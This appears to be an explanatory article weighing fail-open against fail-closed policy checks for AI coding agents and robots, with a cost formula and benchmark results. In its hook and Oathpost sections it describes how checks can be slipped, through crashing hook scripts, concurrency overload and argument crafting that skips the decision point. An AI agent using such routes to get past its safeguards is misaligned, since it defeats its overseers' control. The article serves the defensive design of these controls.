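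The permissive default has two exceptions. Anthropic can require the settings for some Team and Enterprise logins, and a session then cannot start without them or a recent copy. If an organisation delivers settings through its own gateway, Claude Code normally exits when the startup fetch fails.

A cached copy is a reasonable compromise for a list of tools that changes a few times a year. It is riskier if an administrator has just withdrawn a permission, because a computer that can't reach the server keeps granting it. Claude Code reduces this risk for a few settings. For example, a cached list of plugins cannot turn off a built-in guard until the server confirms the list. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a stricter design for high-assurance use, in which a broker rejects every request if it cannot reach the service that lists withdrawn permissions.

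Hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set points, can also fail without blocking anything. An organisation might use one to inspect each shell command. Anthropic explained in its 2025 documentation that exit code 2 blocks the call, while any other error code produces a message and lets execution continue. *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a blog post from 2026, reports the same behaviour. A Python script that crashes normally exits with code 1, so a bug in the script can let through a command it was supposed to block.

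### The argument for staying available

The usual argument for failing open is that outages are more common than attacks, and an agent that stops during every outage isn't much use. Suppose that a fraction p of the calls made during an outage are ones the policy would have denied. Each does harm H if it runs, and refusing a legitimate call costs L. Failing open is cheaper on average only if

pH < (1 − p)L

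Suppose the policy check returns no answer for 1,000 calls, and one of them is forbidden. Allowing them all does less harm than refusing them all only if the forbidden call does less than 999 times as much harm as one wrong refusal. This may be true for an agent that only reads public web pages, but probably not for one that can send payments.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for confidential data in prompts to coding agents. The filter blocks the prompt after a timeout, an API error or an unreadable reply, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer for agents that also denies an action if its decision component crashes or times out.

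The formula also assumes that failures are unrelated to what the agent is doing, which isn't always true. Oathpost's decision point accepts at most 64 requests at once and returns an error to the rest, so an agent in `open_with_alert` mode could escape the policy by making too many calls at once. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, compared four places where Oathpost can intercept a call. In five of 1,360 generated test cases, the call's arguments caused one of the four to skip the decision point, and with the default fail mode it didn't stop those calls. An agent following an attacker's instructions could produce such arguments on purpose, which would make p much higher during these failures than at other times.

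Failing open also preserved less availability in Shaw's tests than the argument suggests. The table shows how many calls ran in five one-minute runs, with each outage lasting 20 seconds. The `open_with_alert` role was one whose calls run whatever the policy decides:

| Fault | `closed` role | `open_with_alert` role |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Database killed | 1,984 | 1,888 |
| Decision point killed | 1,797 | 1,770 |
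| Counter store killed | 2,018 | 1,989 |

The `open_with_alert` role never had a call refused, but it completed no more calls than the `closed` role, probably because each call still waited for the decision point, and sometimes retried, before the client library stopped trying. A client that recorded the outage and skipped the wait would complete more calls, but it would also run more of them without a check.

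When the check is working, failing closed seems to add very little overhead. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compared several versions of a program that runs agents' tool calls. In 100 trials with invalid or outdated authorisation, the fail-open version performed every unauthorised action and the simplest fail-closed version performed none. The fail-closed version was no slower. A version that also kept durable records and could recover from crashes ran at about one-seventh of the fail-open speed, so record-keeping was the main source of overhead in Xu's tests, as in Shaw's. Neither study measured how often decision points fail in real use, which an organisation would need to know to estimate how much work it would lose.

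The case for failing open is strongest where refusing to act is dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a control layer for robots that fails closed by default, but warns that this could cause failures in time-critical operations. A robot that stops responding while holding something heavy may do more damage than one that finishes the movement.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this for robots that a language model controls. Ordinary actions are blocked when the check returns no answer, but a separate policy can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. That policy has to be stored on the robot because the robot can't fetch it without a network connection.
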